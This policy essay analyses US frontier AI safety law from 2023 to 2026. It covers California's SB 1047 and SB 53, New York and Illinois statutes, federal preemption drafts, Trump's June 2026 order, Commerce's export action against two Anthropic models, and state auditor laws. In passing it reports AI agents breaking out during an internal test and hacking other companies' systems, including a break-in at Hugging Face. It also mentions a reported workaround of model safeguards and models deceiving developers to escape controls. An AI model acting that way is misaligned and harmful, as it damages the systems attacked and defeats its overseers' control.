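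President Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, to demand reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the training, how the company protected the model's weights, and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

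The order required companies to report dangers but not to reduce them. If a model failed a bioweapons test, its developer had to tell the government but could still release the model. The public had no right to see the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. If Congress had written the same duty into a statute, he could not have removed it alone. Commerce issued export controls on model weights in Biden's last days as president, and the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

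In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute examine their new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI but kept the testing programme, and CAISI later signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. CAISI can test the models early but can't stop a release.

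### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California legislators began work on a statute while Biden's order was in force. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only models whose training took more than $100 million in computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

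Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, but objected that the bill would have covered a very large model doing harmless work and not a small, specialised one doing something dangerous. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and more evaluation by outsiders.

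Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around that advice. He kept the 10^26 threshold, the written safety plan, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He left out the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audit. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. His stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only very large models, but SB 53 does too. The main change is that SB 53 demands much less of their developers.

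New York legislators borrowed more from the vetoed SB 1047. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 included the $100 million test, the 72-hour deadline and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The penalties also appear related. SB 1047 set its main maximum at 10 percent of a model's computing cost, rising to 30 percent for later violations. New York's maximums of $10 million and $30 million are the same percentages of a $100 million training run. Governor Hochul's amendments replaced most of these provisions with SB 53's text but kept the 72-hour deadline.

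Illinois combined SB 53's main duties with New York's reporting deadline and reduced penalties. It also brought back the yearly outside audit that Wiener had dropped.

The safety framework at the centre of all three laws began as a company policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish similar documents. The states turned such promises into legal duties.

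Bullock writes that Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 federal draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The draft also copies SB 53's yearly recommendation on updating the law's definitions, but the recommendations would start in 2028 instead of 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The sponsors did make some substantive changes. Their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and their list of reportable incidents omits cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Still, Obernolte had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws only a year earlier, and much of his own bill now came from state law. This is strong evidence that the states' ideas have influenced policy beyond their borders.

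### What Congress has proposed

Bullock says that most federal AI bills before June 2026 were notable mainly for their "inoffensiveness". He names the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as an exception. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would have barred companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme.

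Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The bill would probably not have covered the break-in itself. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that threshold would exempt a completely new model for its first months on the market, when the least is known about it.

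### The June order and the action against Fable 5

Trump revived federal review of frontier models on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to identify the most capable models. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

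Developers are free to refuse, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. Newsday reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead.

The order covers a narrower set of dangers than SB 53. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The public also couldn't see how the reviews would work, and on September 9 a coalition was still urging Trump to publish the framework for them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

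Ten days after Trump said his order gave no power to license new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different legal power to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

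Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters. The law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Researchers had reportedly used the workaround to access hacking abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block.

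Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Commerce did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law, but when a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5 over the internet, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

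On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal made it less likely that a court would ever rule on whether the order was lawful.

The order may have affected other companies too. Mayer Brown reports that, also on June 26, another developer agreed to the government's request to release its new models to a small group of partners first. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

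State law played no visible part in this. The state laws don't require a method of getting around a model's safeguards to be reported unless it leads to serious harm, and no state official could have ordered Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Neither Congress nor any state has created such a process.

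### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All except xAI had made similar promises to Biden's White House in 2023.

Under the one-page accord, each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

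No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Some of the companies' promises overlap with duties they already have under SB 53 or will have once Illinois's audits begin. The board committee goes beyond the state laws, which don't require one.

The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Voluntary safety frameworks did become compulsory in California, but only after the legislature passed SB 53.

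### Europe's rules and the states' share of the credit

European law makes the states look less important. Since August 2, 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

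European fines can also be much larger. The European Commission, which gained the power to impose them in August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Congress could not preempt the European duties, so developers would still have to meet them if it preempted the state laws.

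European law does not make the state laws redundant. It covers models that companies offer in Europe, while SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A European regulator also has no duty to warn an American state about a danger there.

In the United States, states have been the main source of lasting rules on catastrophic AI risk. Biden's reporting requirement came first, but it ended with his presidency. California's SB 53 remains in force under a hostile president because only the state's legislature, a court or Congress can remove it.

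However, only three states have passed frontier safety laws. All three have Democratic governors, and two of them mostly adapted California's text. Utah's attempt failed after the White House opposed it. A handful of legislators and two governors, Newsom and Hochul, made most of the important decisions.

Washington has done less than the states to set rules, but it has shown much more power to act. When federal officials thought a model was dangerous, they had it off the market within hours. But they gave other developers no standard to follow, and they lifted the restriction 18 days later. To remedy this, Bullock proposes a federal statute with a proper procedure. The record supports that proposal, because no state can run classified tests or control access to a model nationwide. It gives much less support to replacing SB 53, since California's disclosure rules did nothing to stop Commerce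 from acting.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control when the new Congress meets on January 3.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, though, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many of them may have been more worried about electricity bills than about catastrophic risks such as bioweapons.

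The incoming congressional leaders have said more about the need for AI legislation than about what it would contain. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, said one of his priorities is protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

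The more detailed plans come from members who work closely on AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She has also drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person.

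Other Democrats want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent agency like the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Democrats may struggle to agree on one bill when their views differ as much as Ansari's and Schumer's.

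Some proposals have Republican support. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on November 10 that would make the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Of all the current proposals, this one makes the best use of powers that only Washington has. It would also need to be reintroduced in January.

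Trump remains the main obstacle to mandatory federal rules. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for them, and Democrats don't have enough votes to override his veto. Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters in an article republished by Claims Journal that legislation is more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

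Investigations will probably come before new laws. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. That deadline is shorter than any state's except the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It is only a request, but from January committees will be able to subpoena documents and testimony.

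The National Law Review predicts that the election will make congressional preemption "far less likely", because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum. The states may also act before Washington again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. SB 53's approach could therefore spread well beyond the three states that have adopted it.

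## What a ban on new state frontier rules would cost

A preemption statute would stop states from enforcing their current frontier laws and from passing stronger ones. Bullock considers the loss of future laws worse than the loss of the three existing ones, which he describes as a foundation for later efforts. He expects that as the risks grow, legislatures will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had no chance in 2026. He also points out that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress barred new state frontier laws, the country might be left indefinitely with rules designed for the models of 2026.

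This argument depends on states using the time. Their record since SB 53 offers some evidence that they would, but less than a list of new laws would suggest.

### What states have added since SB 53

Nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois imposed similar duties and added a yearly audit. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how.

Like the federal bills, SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, whom California calls IVOs. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide what a firm must show to become an IVO and how it can lose that status, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider a firm's technical expertise and independence. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

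No developer has to hire an IVO, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the system voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an assessment, because a court could count it as relevant evidence if someone later sued over harm from the developer's model.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, a person or firm must join a public registry before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm that checked whether a developer was following its SB 53 framework would have to register. It would also have to tell the developer about each deficiency it found, state what it had been unable to examine, and keep its records for ten years. The state could remove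 a firm from the registry for breaking the rules.

The law also limits movement between developers and auditors. If an engineer left a developer's safety team in March 2029 and joined an audit firm, the firm couldn't assign her to audit her old work until March 2030. The rule is looser for auditors who move to developers. They can't negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, but they could accept one the day after the audit ended.

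Neither law requires a developer to do anything, so they added little protection in 2026. Their value depends on a later law that requires audits. Both would probably survive the federal bills, which preempt rules for developers, but California would then have a system for approving auditors and no power to make a frontier developer hire one.

### Weakened bills and second attempts

Legislators weakened both bills before passing them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill's first version would have let private bodies certify models as safe. Developers of certified models would have had a legal presumption in their favor if sued. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has none of these. Dropping the presumption probably helps future victims, but dropping the commission leaves the work to an agency with many other duties.

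An earlier version of AB 1405 would have started the registry in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a client for a year after an audit. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed it. The state agency estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A committee shelved the bill in August 2025.

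Virginia scaled back its proposal further. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) originally proposed a licensing system for IVOs under the state's information technology agency. The enacted version, in the *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a system would work and whether any state agency could run it. Legislators gave the commission $25,000 and a deadline of November 1, 2026.

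Most states have done less than that. In Ohio, which has no substantial AI regulation, one House committee has eight AI bills before it, and its Republican chair says none is ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Those bills concern matters such as chatbots and altered images, so they offer little direct evidence about frontier safety, but they show that public concern does not always produce a law.

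This is good evidence against any claim that states steadily tighten their rules. But rejected ideas have often come back. The yearly audit requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 became law in Illinois less than two years later, and AB 1405 passed a year after the committee shelved it. A ban on new state laws would prevent such second attempts, which would be a real loss even if most of them would have failed.

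### The laws states may pass in 2027

California has the most ambitious plans for the next session. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. The recommendations would require independent testing, set state safety standards and let officials shut down a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports.

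Officials could order a shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.

The experts also suggest that the state could assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state chose the auditor, a strict auditor would not have to worry about the developer replacing it. Illinois and both federal texts let developers choose,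 so California could go further than Congress has proposed.

If Congress passed either the June draft or the July bill before California acted, the main proposals would probably fare as follows:

| California proposal | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing by licensed auditors | Blocked, at least before release | Blocked |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Blocked before release, unclear after it | Blocked |
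| Emergency shutdown orders | Unclear: may be allowed for released models | Probably allowed, but may clash with the federal suspension power |
| Limits on using AI to design AI | Blocked | Probably allowed: not a disclosure, audit or report |
| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development | Blocked | Unclear: may not describe a model or how its developer handles catastrophic risk |
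| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Oddly, the July bill would stop California from asking for an incident report a day sooner, but might let the state restrict how companies build their next models, which developers would surely find more burdensome. Bullock's argument is therefore strongest against the June draft, which would block most of the list. The July bill would block less, but its ban would have no end date.

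Other states have plans too. Keith reports that Fiefia will reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, where lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose their own auditors. In New York, Gounardes has already introduced bills on independent reviews and minimum standards. None of these proposals is law, and the record in California and Virginia suggests that legislators will weaken some of them.

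### Whether states could run stronger laws

State officials would have a much harder job with an emergency shutdown power than they do under SB 53. An official might have to decide within hours whether a model was escaping control, and a mistaken shutdown could cut off customers across the country.

Even a single technical investigation can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A state that depended on such help could hardly claim to be independent of the company it was investigating.

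California's experts would leave most of the testing to licensed auditors, who would have to give regulators their full findings. The state would then need fewer engineers, but officials would still have to recognise a poor audit. States are better placed to bring lawsuits. The week Newsom released the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports.

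States' lack of technical staff is a good reason to prefer federal officials for emergency shutdowns, but a weaker reason to block compulsory audits or faster reports, which a state could require without testing models itself. Some state legislators would prefer that Congress set the rules. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, said a robust federal law on catastrophic risk would be better than 50 state ones, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. But he said federal inaction had left states "no choice" but to fill the gaps.

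Supporters of preemption could also cite Bullock's prediction. If states are about to pass much stronger laws, Congress has more reason to act before California limits how every leading company uses AI in research. That is a fair objection to letting one state decide for the country, but the remedy is a federal decision about this use of AI, and neither text limits it.

### How long three years is

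The June draft's ban would expire after three years. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

METR's measurements give some idea of what he means. METR estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%, and calls this the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

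In three years, time horizons would become about 50 times longer at the slower rate and about 5,000 times longer at the faster rate. If models could handle one-hour tasks at the start of the ban, by the end they could handle 50-hour tasks at the slower rate, or tasks that would take a person more than two working years at the faster rate.

These results differ by a factor of a hundred, which is a reason not to trust either as a forecast. METR also says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a longer horizon doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous. But even the slower rate implies a very large change, and a legislature writing rules in 2026 could not know which new safeguards that change would require.

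### The day the ban expires

If the June draft became law on December 15, 2026, its ban would end on December 15, 2029. If Congress did nothing, the federal transparency and audit duties would end too.

California could then enforce SB 53 again, probably without having to pass it a second time. A developer might argue otherwise, because the draft forbids states to "continue in effect" any law it covers. But in *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court let Kansas apply its alcohol ban to imported liquor after Congress removed the federal obstacle, although Kansas had not passed the ban again.

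However, the state would return to a law from 2025, and writing a new one would take time. California's legislature could pass a bill in August 2030, and it would normally take effect on January 1, 2031, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. If the bill gave an agency as long to prepare as SB 813 does, the new system would not be ready until 2032. A three-year ban could therefore delay a new state safeguard by five years.

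Congress could shorten the delay by deleting the word "establish" from the June draft's ban. States could then pass laws during the ban that would take effect when it ended. These laws would place no burden on developers while the ban lasted and would show them which rules to expect afterwards.

Congress might also extend the ban. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress renewed that ban several times before making it permanent in 2016. An expiry date gives supporters of regulation some leverage, because companies that wanted an extension would need their votes and might accept stronger federal duties in return. But an extension could pass inside a large spending bill with little review of whether the law had worked. Bullock's fear of an indefinite freeze is therefore reasonable even if the ban is written as temporary.

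### Federal updates in place of state laws

A federal agency could keep some rules current while states were barred from writing new ones. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that CAISI's yearly recommendations on the June draft's definitions would start only in January 2028. CAISI could owe Congress as few as two sets before the law expired, and Congress could ignore both. Commerce's power to write regulations would be more useful. If auditors found a better test for bioweapons risk, Commerce could require developers to describe their use of it without a new statute.

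Regulations can't easily add new kinds of duties, though. The July bill sets the 72-hour reporting deadline in its text, so the Under Secretary probably could not shorten it to the 48 hours that California's experts recommend. Congress would also have to pass a new law to limit the use of AI to design AI.

Unless Congress passed a new statute, updates to the federal rules would also depend on a single office. If the Under Secretary refused to update a rule, no other official could write a stronger one for the whole country. A federal floor would let the Under Secretary update the national rules and let states add duties that federal officials had overlooked or rejected.
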